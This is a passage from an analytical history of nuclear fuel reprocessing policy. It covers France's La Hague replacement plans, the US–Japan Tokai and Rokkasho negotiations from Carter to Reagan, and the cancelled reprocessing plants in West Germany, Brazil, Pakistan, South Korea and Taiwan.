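The case for keeping the French plants open is that they preserve industrial skill, and France has sustained this industry where others failed. Kuperman found that five of the world's six commercial factories for this kind of MOX had closed early, leaving only Melox. Britain's failed factory had passed some of its orders to Areva. If France closed its plants and later needed fast reactors, it would have to train a new workforce and rebuild the supply chain. But the skill is worth keeping only if someone will want the plutonium. Melox has small orders from Japan and the Netherlands, but its main customer is EDF, and Kuperman reported that EDF refused to buy more MOX because of the cost.

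### Replacing La Hague

The government plans to continue reprocessing into the next century. *La place des SMR/AMR dans la stratégie énergétique de l'Etat* (DGEC, 2026) presents the energy ministry's two-phase plan. Orano is to build two storage pools, a plutonium store and a new MOX factory, Melox 2, by 2040. It would later add a third pool and a reprocessing plant, La Hague 2. According to CNDP (2026), the national commission for public debate, the new plant could reprocess all types of spent fuel, which the existing plants cannot. *Aval du Futur*, by the engineering firm Egis, puts its capacity at 1,200 tonnes a year, about the same as that of the existing plants. Orano expects the new facilities to operate until 2125.

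Only the storage is urgent, because the safety regulator, ASNR, expects the existing pools at La Hague to fill up by about 2040. The Commission nationale d'évaluation reports that decades of monitoring have found no sign of damage to French fuel stored in water, so France does not face the corrosion problem that worried Parker in Britain. Orano is studying whether the present reprocessing plants can run until about 2060, which would let it put off La Hague 2 until 2055 or later. France could build the pools first and decide on reprocessing once it knows whether fast reactors work.

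In October, Gousseau (2026) reported in *On est né avec le nucléaire* that people living near La Hague have started to object, although many of them grew up with the nuclear industry. Parliament is due to consider a bill that would secure the first phase.

Foreign customers paid for the construction of UP3, but in March 2025 the Nuclear Policy Council decided that EDF, as the future customer, should provide most of the money for the new programme, according to the council's communiqué on Connaissance des Énergies. EDF has long valued the plutonium that the new plants will separate at zero.

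## Japan: the Tokai compromise and the Rokkasho plant

Carter could only ask Britain and France to delay reprocessing, but he could block it in Japan. Nearly all the spent fuel in Japan had come from the United States as fresh fuel. Under the two countries' nuclear agreement, Japan could reprocess it only if both governments first determined that inspectors could effectively safeguard the material. In the summer of 1977, Japan had a new reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura, on the coast north-east of Tokyo, and needed that determination to start it.

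Japan finished the Tokai plant, supplied by a French contractor, just as Carter's policy took effect. The timing was awkward for Washington because American officials had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the plant, according to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a briefing paper from November 1980. The pilot plant had less than a sixth of Barnwell's capacity and was meant to give Japanese engineers experience and supply plutonium for research on breeders and other advanced reactors.

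Japan depended on the Middle East for about three-quarters of its energy, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda publicly called Tokai a matter of life and death. He raised it with Carter twice. Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador, reported that Tokai had become the main political issue between the two countries.

The American legal right covered only whether inspections at Tokai would work, but Carter wanted to use it more broadly. His larger objection was that a government could end the inspections and keep the plutonium, and better inspection equipment could not prevent that.

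### The three options of July 1977

In June Carter told his negotiators to explore running Tokai without producing pure plutonium. The main candidate was coprocessing, which leaves some uranium mixed with the plutonium so that the product cannot be used directly in a bomb. A team of American and Japanese experts spent two weeks in Japan comparing 14 technical alternatives and found several that looked feasible but none that was foolproof.

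On 30 July, Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) narrowed the choice to three options in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*. Gerard Smith was Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, and the other two were senior State Department officials.

| Option | How Tokai would run | Added cost to Japan | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As designed, with a limited amount of American-supplied fuel, while the IAEA tried out new inspection equipment | About $15 million | Japan would separate pure plutonium, and Brazil, Pakistan or India could demand the same treatment |
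| 2 | As designed for about 70 tonnes of fuel, followed by a major coprocessing experiment | $49–380 million | The United States would still be approving plutonium separation for a time |
| 3 | Only for coprocessing experiments, after modification | $57–400 million | Japan would face a long delay and might lose the contractor's warranty |

The cost ranges are wide because they depend on how much uranium stayed in the mixture, whether Japan could buy plutonium elsewhere, and whether the estimate counted debt on idle equipment. Options 2 and 3 cost almost the same, so the choice between them was mainly about delay and politics. Smith and colleagues warned that the Japanese would see option 3 as discrimination, since the United States was not requiring the Europeans to coprocess and had never done it itself.

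They also admitted that few experts thought coprocessing made much difference to proliferation. A government with a reprocessing plant could remove the remaining uranium with one more chemical step. Option 2 therefore let Carter approve the plant while continuing the search for alternatives. Every State Department office that reviewed the paper supported option 2, and Carter chose it, although option 3 had been his own suggestion.

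The officials worried that American companies would ask why Japan could start Tokai while Barnwell stood idle. They answered that Barnwell was a commercial plant, and that the United States had reprocessed fuel before and already had enough plutonium for its own breeder research, while Japan lacked both plutonium and experience. This was a reasonable answer to Barnwell's owners, but a poor one to give South Korea or Brazil, which had even less experience than Japan. The arguments that set Japan apart from those two countries were that it had an established programme of advanced reactors, had already built its plant, and belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though South Korea belonged to the treaty too.

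### What each side conceded in September

Smith went to Tokyo to negotiate, and the two governments announced an agreement on 12 September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. At 0.8 to 1% plutonium, that fuel would yield roughly 800 to 1,000 kg, enough for 100 to 125 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

The United States let Japan run Tokai as designed and allowed well over the 70 tonnes of fuel in the options paper. It also let Japan put off the decision on coprocessing for two years, to wait for more research and the report from INFCE, the international study of fuel cycles.

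In return Japan postponed a plant for converting plutonium solution into solid oxide. It had already paid a West German firm $5 million of the $15 million price. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, quotes Smith's view that this was a real sacrifice. Without the plant Japan could not make any plutonium fuel of its own for about two years. Japan also promised that, while INFCE was running, it would make no "major moves" towards a second reprocessing plant with a planned capacity of 1,500 tonnes a year. Both governments said they did not expect to use plutonium in ordinary reactors in the near term.

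Breakdowns restricted Tokai's output more than the 99-tonne limit did. The plant was shut more often than it ran, and by November 1980, after two extensions of the agreement, it had reprocessed only about 79 tonnes. The coprocessing experiment also made little progress. When an American official expressed hope that Japan would convert the main plant, Atsuhiko Yatabe of the Japanese foreign ministry replied that this would be difficult and take a long time.

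Japan was able to prepare for the second plant without breaking its promise. In 1979 it changed its rules so that private companies could reprocess fuel, and Smith agreed with the Japanese science minister that this was not a "major move". The companies then formed a consortium to buy land and to design and build the plant. A week before Carter left office in January 1981, an interim agreement allowed Tokai to reprocess another 50 tonnes of fuel. Japan promised to make no major moves on the second plant before 1 June, but the consortium could hold consultations and survey possible sites.

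Japanese officials objected much more to restraint on Japan than to restraint on countries without reprocessing plants. In the 1977 talks Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to the foreign ministry, conceded that plutonium was "not an economic fuel" for the moment. He still wanted Japan to continue its research, and proposed limiting such work to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. The Americans called this proposal "frankly discriminatory", although Carter had made a similar distinction when speaking to reporters in April.

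### Case-by-case approval under the 1978 Act

Tokai was too small to reprocess all of Japan's spent fuel, so the utilities had contracts with Britain and France. They needed American consent to ship the fuel there too, through a form known as an MB-10. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made consent harder to give. Section 131 let officials approve reprocessing, or a transfer for reprocessing, only if it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get timely warning if a country without nuclear weapons diverted the plutonium. They then had to submit each approval to Congress and wait 15 days of continuous session.

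Individual members of Congress could use the waiting period to delay a shipment. In September 1978 one congressman wrote to Carter about a plan by Tokyo Electric to send spent fuel to Windscale and called a hearing. The 15 days ran out, but the government put off its final decision, according to the congressional hearing record. Mansfield reported that the Japanese found it "rather embarrassing" to ask for permission every time.

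During INFCE, the administration approved shipments if a utility was short of storage space, or if its contract predated April 1977 and its government was helping to look for alternatives. In February 1980, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Smith (1980) told Carter in *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* that the United States had not denied a single request. Japan faced delay and uncertainty, but the United States never used its veto.

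The Act also gave Japan more reason to complain about unequal treatment. The United States had no right to stop Euratom members from reprocessing fuel within Europe. Congress told the president to obtain this right by March 1980 or end nuclear cooperation with them, but let him extend the deadline, and Carter did. Smith thought the threat was hardly credible, since less than a fifth of Euratom's future fuel would come from the United States. Japan, which had agreed to limits at Tokai, still had to ask for permission that West Germany did not need.

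### Smith and Oplinger in 1980

When INFCE ended in February 1980, Smith wanted to stop approving each request separately. He proposed giving Japan and the advanced Euratom countries permission for several years at a time to reprocess American-supplied fuel and use the plutonium in breeders and other advanced reactors. Washington would be able to interrupt that permission only if a country seriously broke the agreement.

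Smith argued that these programmes would continue with or without American approval, and that American influence over them was shrinking as other suppliers of reactors and fuel appeared. He told Carter that obstructing reprocessing in Japan would do "major damage" to relations and help non-proliferation only indirectly. Japan could already separate plutonium at Tokai. Smith thought a large commercial plant would set a less dangerous precedent than Tokai, presumably because a more troublesome country would find a large plant harder to copy. Richard Holbrooke, who handled East Asia at the State Department, warned that refusing to change the policy could "open a fissure" in the alliance.

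In return, Smith wanted the allies to put off using plutonium in ordinary reactors, support international storage of surplus plutonium, and sell nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites. He also wanted their help with countries such as Pakistan and South Africa. In *Non-Proliferation Planning Assumptions*, a memorandum of 23 May to Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, he wrote that the administration had been wrong in 1977 to think its fuel exports gave it enough power to win others over.

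Smith's proposal went to the Policy Review Committee (PRC), a senior group in the National Security Council system. The PRC's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980) gave Carter the choice of continuing to decide case by case or giving advance approval for specified breeder and advanced reactor programmes. A cautious version of advance approval covered only programmes to which a country had substantially committed itself before April 1977. Smith's version also covered commitments made during the next ten years. By his account, the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the military chiefs all agreed with him. The Council on Environmental Quality and Gerald Oplinger, a member of the National Security Council staff, were opposed.

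Oplinger saw no need to change position, since "nobody is hurting" and the existing rules allowed enough plutonium for reasonable research. He found little evidence that allied governments, as distinct from their nuclear officials, considered the dispute urgent. He described Smith's plan as a surrender to the allies' views in exchange for loosely worded promises. If the allies only postponed using plutonium in ordinary reactors, they could build up large stocks and would face great pressure to use them when the delay ended.

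Britain, France and Japan each planned a large new plant. Oplinger calculated that any one of them would more than meet the needs of every breeder research programme in the world, and that together they would leave a surplus of several hundred tonnes of plutonium by 2000. He thought the consent rights covered more than half the fuel bound for the new European plants, and he proposed using those rights to take away the plants' customers before they were finished. Smith had already complained, in his memorandum to Muskie written six days before Oplinger's, that his opponents "overestimate our ability to impose restraint" on plutonium separation abroad.

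#### How much of the fuel did Washington control?

The PRC paper gave a much lower figure than Oplinger's. It estimated that Japan would supply 5,600 tonnes of fuel by 2000, or 24% of what the new European plants could handle. Japan accounted for over 90% of the American-supplied fuel in question, so the total under American control would be no more than about 27% of that capacity.

The contracts for THORP fall between the two estimates. Japan booked 38% of the 7,000 tonnes planned for the first ten years. Adding all the fuel from Switzerland, Spain, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands would bring the share to about 55%, but Italy and the Netherlands belonged to Euratom and did not need American consent. Oplinger's estimate was therefore probably too high for THORP, though closer than the PRC paper's. Part of the gap exists because the PRC paper compared Japanese fuel with the plants' full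 capacity, while the plants depended on the customers they could sign up.

But refusing consent would have hurt Japan first. Its utilities had agreed to pay 27% of the construction costs of the European plants, and had already paid at least $110 million towards reprocessing charges. The officials also feared that a refusal would push Japan to build its own second plant sooner. The United States could try to block that plant too, since it controlled nearly all the fuel, but the officials doubted that any president could hold Japan back while Europe went ahead.

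#### How certain was the surplus?

Oplinger presented a large plutonium surplus as almost certain if the plants went ahead. The PRC paper gave a range for Europe and Japan together in 2000, from little or no surplus if the plants opened late and ran at less than a third of capacity to more than 350 tonnes if everything went to plan. An intermediate case gave about 100 tonnes in Europe and 60 in Japan. All three cases assumed that breeders and other advanced reactors would use some of the plutonium.

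Robert Gallucci of the State Department's policy planning staff questioned that assumption. He saw no good reason for the United States or its allies to commit to breeders yet. He also warned that abandoning the 1977 policy might reduce US credibility rather than increase US influence.

Some Japanese experts agreed with the sceptics. In mid-1980 the American embassy learned of a draft report by the Japanese Atomic Energy Research Institute. The report found that a second plant was unnecessary because Tokai could supply all the plutonium Japan would need for research. A White House official called it "something of a bombshell". It supported Carter's claim that even a country without oil could defer commercial reprocessing. But Japan's industry ministry favoured the second plant, and Yatabe told Smith that it "simply had to be pursued".

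Carter let Smith hold exploratory talks but wrote that he might not want to go ahead with the proposals. Smith met Yatabe on 30 July and stressed that Washington had made no decisions, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1980). Yatabe could not promise that the second plant would separate only as much plutonium as Japan's advanced reactors needed. Carter lost the election in November, and Smith's talks ended without an agreement.

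### The advance consent of 1988

Ronald Reagan gave Japan most of what Smith had proposed. In October 1981 his administration loosened American control over Tokai, according to the National Security Archive's *Reagan Administration Eased Back on Carter-Era Restrictions; Relations with Japan Prioritized*. Mansfield, whom Reagan had kept on as ambassador, had called the restrictions a "thorn in the Japanese side" and wanted to remove them completely. Senator John Glenn, who had helped draft the 1978 Act, opposed an exception for Japan.

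In June 1982 Reagan formally decided to offer Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel and use the plutonium in certain programmes (White House, *National Security Decision Directive Number 39*, 1982). The two governments reached a new nuclear agreement in 1987, and Congress approved it the following year. Japan no longer had to seek US approval for each shipment or batch of fuel. The agreement's initial term ran until 2018.

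Between 1977 and 1981 Carter used the consent rights to slow Tokai a little, delay the conversion plant and keep Japan from openly committing to a second reprocessing plant. In 1988 the United States gave up its routine say over how much plutonium Japan separated.

### Monju and Rokkasho

Monju was Japan's prototype breeder, the kind of reactor the government said it needed the plutonium for. It ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years, and the government decided in late 2016 to close it. The National Security Archive calls it a "tremendously expensive boondoggle". Japan remained interested in fast reactors but had no other large breeder to replace Monju.

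Japan went ahead with its second reprocessing plant without the breeder reactors. Construction began at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, in 1993, five years after Congress approved the agreement. *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (Suzuki, 2023) described the project as more than 25 years behind schedule. The plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, then hoped to finish by September 2024, but Suzuki expected another postponement.

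In August 2024 Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited postponed completion of the Rokkasho plant for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes much of the delay to a long review of how the ground under the plant would move in an earthquake. Japan's nuclear regulator was also concerned that the company was letting the schedule drive its work. World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* reported that the company's president, Naohiro Masuda, blamed the length of the review.

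Each delay raises the cost, because the company has to maintain an unfinished plant. When the cost estimate rose again in 2025, the public body that oversees reprocessing funds cited this extra maintenance, new safety rules, measures to keep the plant running stably and general price increases (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Rokkasho costs rise again*, 2025).

The March 2027 deadline is also in doubt. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where Rokkasho is located, said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted that the date had not changed (Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026)). Even if the company finishes on time, it plans to cut up the first fuel between October 2027 and March 2028.

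Japan has another reason to continue the project. It is running out of room for spent fuel and has no workable plan for permanent disposal, according to the Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). The government also wants to use more nuclear power, with up to five replacement reactors by the 2040s. But reprocessing leaves highly radioactive waste, and Japan has not chosen a site to bury it (nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026)).

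### Japan's plutonium stock

By 2017 Japan owned about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for 6,000 bombs. Only about 11 tonnes were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities had sent their fuel. In July 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would reduce the stock. The National Security Archive cites a Reuters report that pressure from the United States and China had influenced the decision.

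The reduction depends on burning the plutonium in ordinary reactors as MOX fuel. In 2009 the utilities aimed to use MOX in 16 to 18 reactors by 2015, but in 2020 they cut the goal to 12 by 2030. They planned to use only 0.7 tonnes of plutonium a year from fiscal 2022 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). At that rate, using up the 48-tonne stock would take almost 70 years, so most of it probably still exists.

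Rokkasho could increase Japan's plutonium stockpile again. Under its operator's January 2026 plan, the plant would separate 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the fiscal year starting in April 2027 and 3.2 tonnes in fiscal 2030. The new MOX factory next to it would produce its first fuel in fiscal 2030, containing 2 tonnes of plutonium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). If both plants meet this plan, Japan will separate 1.2 tonnes more plutonium in fiscal 2030 than it puts into fuel at Rokkasho, in addition to what the plant will have separated since 2027.

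### Whose forecast was better?

Oplinger was right that reprocessing would produce plutonium faster than breeder reactors could use it, but the surplus came later and was smaller than he predicted. When Britain stopped reprocessing, it held about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, including foreign-owned material. France held 78 tonnes at the end of 2013, and Japan held 11 tonnes on its own territory in 2017. These stocks total about 230 tonnes, but the figures date from more than a decade after 2000, the year his prediction was for. Much of the British plutonium came from Magnox fuel, which the three new plants were not built to treat. He also expected all three plants to be running by 2000, and Rokkasho is still not running.

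Oplinger's reasoning about what would happen next was better than his numbers. He wrote that even if breeders failed, countries might burn plutonium in ordinary reactors because reprocessing their waste had left them with too much of it. France began doing this in 1987, and Japan now relies on it to reduce its stock. Oplinger was also right to worry that other countries would cite Japan's example. South Korea has since asked why it may not do the same.

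Smith correctly predicted that Japan and the main European allies would continue reprocessing. But he argued for accommodating them partly because their breeder reactors seemed promising, and Superphénix and Monju both performed poorly and closed. He also recommended the relaxation in the hope of preventing the use of plutonium in ordinary reactors, which was one of the main things he wanted in return, but it did not prevent this.

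Smith's claim that American influence was waning holds up better for Europe than for Japan. In 1980 the American embassy in Tokyo reported that Japan depended too heavily on American enrichment and reactor parts to risk losing them by opposing US policy too strongly. The embassy thought Japan would build its second plant only with an assurance that Washington would not stand in the way, which Reagan later gave.

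The embassy's report does not prove that a refusal would have done little damage. A government can comply with an ally's demand and still resent it, and Fukuda had staked much of his reputation on Tokai. Smith's warning of major damage was never tested, because Carter compromised in 1977 and his administration approved the shipments to Europe. For the same reason, nobody found out whether Oplinger could have stopped the European plants by denying them Japanese customers. His best chance would have been at THORP, where construction did not start until 1984 and Japan was the largest customer.

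## West Germany, Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan: plants that were cancelled or never built

Britain, France and Japan built large reprocessing plants, but five other governments that had planned or wanted one did not get one. Carter's deferral in April 1977 cannot have caused the two earliest decisions. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant in December 1975, and Taiwan had given up reprocessing by October 1976, when Ford publicly welcomed its decision. The other three projects failed after the deferral, so the American example is at least a possible cause.

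| Government | Planned plant | What happened | Before or after 7 April 1977? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Pilot plant from France | Seoul cancelled the purchase in December 1975 | Before |
| Taiwan | Reprocessing of its own | Taipei gave it up by October 1976 | Before |
| Pakistan | Plant from France | France withdrew in May 1978 | After |
| Brazil | Pilot plant from West Germany | Brazil postponed it indefinitely | After |
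| West Germany | Large plant at Gorleben, then a smaller one at Wackersdorf | Lower Saxony rejected Gorleben in 1979, and construction at Wackersdorf stopped in 1989 | After |

West Germany was an industrial ally already committed to plutonium, so Carter asked it for something different from what he asked of the other four.

### Gorleben and Wackersdorf

West Germany had run a small pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe since 1971. In 1974 the federal government began to promote a "nuclear park", which would put reprocessing, fuel manufacture and waste disposal together on top of a salt dome. Its reprocessing plant would handle 1,500 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

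West Germany's electricity companies did not want to pay for a reprocessing plant. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the government threatened in 1976 to refuse operating licences to new nuclear power stations, some of them almost finished, unless the companies produced concrete plans for one. They formed a company to build it, and on 22 February 1977 the state of Lower Saxony offered a site at Gorleben, near the East German border.

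Carter announced the deferral six weeks later, but the West German government continued with its reprocessing plans. By 1978 federal law required utilities to show six years ahead how they would manage their spent fuel, and the government accepted only reprocessing. That year the utilities signed contracts with France and Britain to cover the years before their own plant was due to open. They had almost no bargaining power over the price because their government was forcing them to buy.

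Farmers, Greens and many local people opposed the Gorleben plant. At a hearing held by Lower Saxony in 1979, international experts warned that radioactive liquid could escape into the air if the waste tanks' cooling failed. Ernst Albrecht, the state's Christian Democratic premier, called the project "technically feasible but politically unenforceable" and rejected it.

Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria and a longtime promoter of nuclear energy, then offered a site near Wackersdorf. By 1983 the utilities had cut the planned capacity to 350 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Few German companies were ordering reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so there would be less fuel to reprocess. The smaller plant would still have separated about 3.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for nearly 440 bombs.

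Design changes and huge protests delayed work on the reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, and its estimated cost rose from 4 billion marks to 10.5 billion by 1989. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the plant also lost a major customer for its plutonium, because the state government refused to let a nearly finished demonstration breeder reactor near the Dutch border start.

The utilities themselves ended the Wackersdorf project. In 1988 Hermann Krämer, who ran the utility Preussen Elektra and chaired the supervisory board of the company building the plant, began secret talks with Cogema about sending more German fuel to La Hague. When the news leaked in 1989, other utilities threatened to sue, and some asked BNFL for a competing offer. BNFL undercut the French price, and Cogema had to match it. Construction at Wackersdorf stopped that year.

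Protest stopped Gorleben directly. At Wackersdorf, it delayed the plant and raised its cost, and French and British offers then gave the utilities a cheaper way to comply with the law. The International Panel on Fissile Materials does not cite American pressure as a factor in either decision. Its members approve of the American turn against reprocessing, so they had little reason to omit one of its successes.

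The French and British plants that Carter had hoped to discourage probably helped to prevent a German one. West German utilities had a legal duty to reprocess their spent fuel, and without La Hague and THORP they would have had nowhere else to send it. The government might have changed the law instead, but it did not allow direct disposal of spent fuel until 1994. West Germany did not give up plutonium when Wackersdorf was cancelled, and German utilities went on sending fuel to France and Britain until 2005.

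### Brazil's deal with West Germany

In June 1975 West Germany signed a contract to sell Brazil two to eight power reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. No exporter had sold the whole fuel cycle before. Brazil had a military government, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was trying to catch up with the nuclear programme of its rival, Argentina.

American policy had helped bring about the sale. The United States had refused to sell Brazil enrichment technology, and in 1974 it stopped signing new contracts for enriched uranium (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later concluded that Brazil had chosen West Germany mainly because the West Germans would supply an enrichment plant.

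The Ford administration disliked the deal but did little to stop it. Ford and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, met the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, in May, July and October 1975 without bringing it up. In June Kissinger assured the German foreign minister that the United States was satisfied with the inspection arrangements, which were stricter than usual because they covered any plant in Brazil that used German know-how as well as the equipment itself. Kissinger was unwilling to put the alliance at risk over the deal, since West Germany was central to the defence of Europe and the contract promised work for 300 German companies during an economic slump.

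Carter had criticised the sale during his campaign, and soon after taking office he sent his vice president, Walter Mondale, to Bonn. His opposition threatened to disrupt relations with West Germany and Brazil, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*. Schmidt had too much at stake politically to back down. On 7 April 1977, the day Carter announced the deferral, West Germany confirmed that it would go ahead.

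Brazil got much less than it had ordered. The German enrichment method, which used a jet nozzle, had never worked on a commercial scale and performed poorly. Brazil had also greatly overestimated how much electricity it would need. As the bills grew, officials began to question whether the country needed such expensive technology, and they postponed the reprocessing plant indefinitely. Carter had been making much the same argument about plutonium, but Cleary traces the Brazilian doubts to Brazil's own finances. Brazil still pursued nuclear technology, and went on to master the production of nuclear fuel in a secret parallel programme.

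### Pakistan's contract with France

Pakistan wanted a reprocessing plant so that it could build a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto came to power after the country lost a war with India in 1971, and within weeks he told its leading nuclear scientists to build a weapon in three years. Pakistan began talks with a French company about reprocessing in 1973, a year before India's nuclear test, and had a contract by 1976. It had only one power reactor, so it could hardly claim to need the plant for fuel. One State Department official told Kissinger that Bhutto wanted "to build a bomb".

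In March 1976 Ford wrote to Bhutto, asking him to consider doing without reprocessing. Bhutto refused. In August the Americans offered him 100 A-7 attack aircraft if he gave up the plant, and after the November election they warned him that Carter might "make an example" of Pakistan. Neither approach worked. The United States would not give the security guarantee that Pakistan had asked for after the Indian test. In 1975 Ford had lifted the arms embargo imposed on Pakistan in 1965, but few weapons had arrived since, so Kissinger saw that threatening to withhold them would have little effect. He also told colleagues, "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia."

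On 2 April 1977, five days before Carter announced the deferral, the State Department proposed a package to him for Pakistan that combined military aid, economic aid and money to buy a French power reactor. Carter favoured only the sale of the less advanced A-5 aircraft and questioned why the United States should pay for a French reactor. By September General Zia-ul-Haq had overthrown Bhutto, and Carter's government had cut off development aid because of the reprocessing contract.

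French officials proposed changing the plant to coprocessing, the method the Americans had wanted Japan to try at Tokai, but Pakistan refused. A government that only wanted reactor fuel could have used the mixed product, so the refusal made the official explanation for the plant even less believable. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's government decided to cancel the sale and told Washington at the end of May 1978.

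Cleary gives American pressure part of the credit. The deferral may have made that pressure a little easier for the French to accept, since American diplomats could no longer be accused of protecting a reprocessing industry at home. France had decided that Pakistan should not have a plant, but it had not adopted Carter's view of plutonium. It was building Superphénix and signing up customers for La Hague at the same time.

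American intelligence analysts wrongly expected the cancellation to make a Pakistani bomb much less likely. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan was leading an effort to enrich uranium, which can produce bomb material without reprocessing. As evidence of this effort mounted, the United States stopped aid again, this time under a 1976 law barring aid to countries that enriched uranium outside international inspection.

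Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. In January 1980 Carter offered $400 million in military and economic aid, which Pakistan rejected as too little. Reagan soon agreed to a larger package, and Congress made an exception to the 1976 law. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### French and German limits on exports

In 1976 the Ford administration persuaded France to promise not to sell reprocessing plants to any more countries, although Giscard would not yet break the existing contract with Pakistan. France later cancelled that sale. In June 1977 West Germany announced that it too would license no more exports of reprocessing plants, but it kept its contract with Brazil.

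These decisions ended the usual way of getting a reprocessing plant, which was to buy one from abroad. Brazil had gone to West Germany, and South Korea and Pakistan to France. A determined government could still build a crude plant itself, as India had done, but it could no longer buy a finished one that came with training and had a respectable commercial purpose.

France had promised before the deferral to make no new sales of reprocessing plants abroad. West Germany announced the same policy two months after the deferral. Carter had asked the allies for this on 7 April, when he said he would not object to their own reprocessing, but the announcement also followed months of American pressure over Brazil. Schmidt may have given up future sales, a small concession, to make it easier to keep the Brazilian contract, which he could not abandon. The deferral could have contributed to his decision,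 but the dates alone are not enough to separate its effect from that of the dispute over Brazil.

Carter's officials regarded export restraint as one of their better results. In May 1980 the PRC reported that suppliers generally accepted the need for it. The suppliers still disagreed about which technologies were dangerous. Switzerland, for example, was selling Argentina a plant to make heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium. The officials thought cooperation among suppliers could stop such exports, but they shared Oplinger's worry about the example the allies were setting.

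### Threats and promises to South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had begun to doubt that the United States would protect his country. In 1969 President Richard Nixon told Asian allies to take on more of their own defence, and in March 1970 the United States told Park it would cut its forces in South Korea from 63,000 to 42,000. Park secretly decided to build nuclear weapons in December 1974. The next year his government negotiated with France for a pilot reprocessing plant.

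Ford's officials raised this at the highest level, which they had not done with West Germany. According to Cleary, the United States threatened to end its help with South Korea's civilian nuclear programme and warned that it might withdraw its remaining troops. Under the same pressure, South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and accepted international inspection in September.

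The Americans could also offer continued protection and help in modernising the South Korean army. In August 1975 James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, told Park that the United States, unlike South Korea, could deter a Soviet nuclear threat. He said a Korean bomb would only give Moscow a justification for threatening the country. South Korea gave up the French plant in December, and American diplomats persuaded France to accept the cancellation.

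The United States had shown no restraint of its own by then. Park's circle looked to the American precedent with Israel, hoping that Washington would come to tolerate a South Korean bomb as it had the Israeli programme.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, warns against giving American pressure too much credit. South Korea's programme was an easy target because it was at such an early stage, and the country went on breaking inspection rules into the early 1980s. New fears of a South Korean bomb arose in 1977, after Carter had promised to withdraw all American ground troops. That summer a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a Korean bomb by giving South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan. The ambassador was baffled because South Korea already had that protection and American nuclear weapons were stationed there.

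Lanoszka argues that allies judge American promises mainly by the troops they can see. If so, Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea gave it a new reason to want plutonium while he was trying to persuade it to do without. He later dropped the plan. His administration also allowed South Korea to acquire a laboratory for examining used fuel, where technicians could practise part of the reprocessing chemistry, and asked only that the laboratory be small.

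Cleary and Lanoszka disagree about which threat works. Cleary thinks South Korea gave way because the whole alliance was in question. Lanoszka thinks that threatening to abandon an ally can make it want a bomb more, and that its dependence on American trade and technology gives Washington better leverage. The events of 1975 don't settle the disagreement, because Washington threatened to withhold both troops and reactors at the same time.

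Cleary did not study Taiwan. The United States deliberately kept its pressure on Taiwan quiet because, according to Lanoszka, it did not want to alarm China and Japan. After giving up reprocessing, Taiwan returned to suspicious nuclear work, as South Korea did. The 1980 PRC paper was too optimistic in counting "potential problems in Korea and Taiwan" among the administration's successes.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions deterred other governments once they had seen what happened to South Korea and Taiwan. Lanoszka doubts that pressure applied in such secrecy could have sent a clear message to anyone else.

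Taiwan eventually accepted a stricter commitment. The Obama administration negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement that required Taiwan to promise not to make nuclear fuel by either enrichment or reprocessing.

### Cleary's four cases

Cleary compared American efforts in South Korea, Pakistan, Brazil and Iran, using declassified documents and earlier histories. For each case he asked what the United States offered or threatened, whether it tried to influence the buyer or the seller, and what other interests it had at stake.

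From 1974 the United States negotiated to sell the Shah of Iran six to eight reactors. It proposed that any reprocessing plant in Iran should belong to several countries, but the Iranians thought this was a way to control them. Kissinger supported such plants in public but called the idea a "fraud" in private, because the host government could expel the foreigners. In May 1976 the Americans offered to buy back the spent fuel instead, though their draft still allowed Iran to reprocess on its own if the other arrangements failed.

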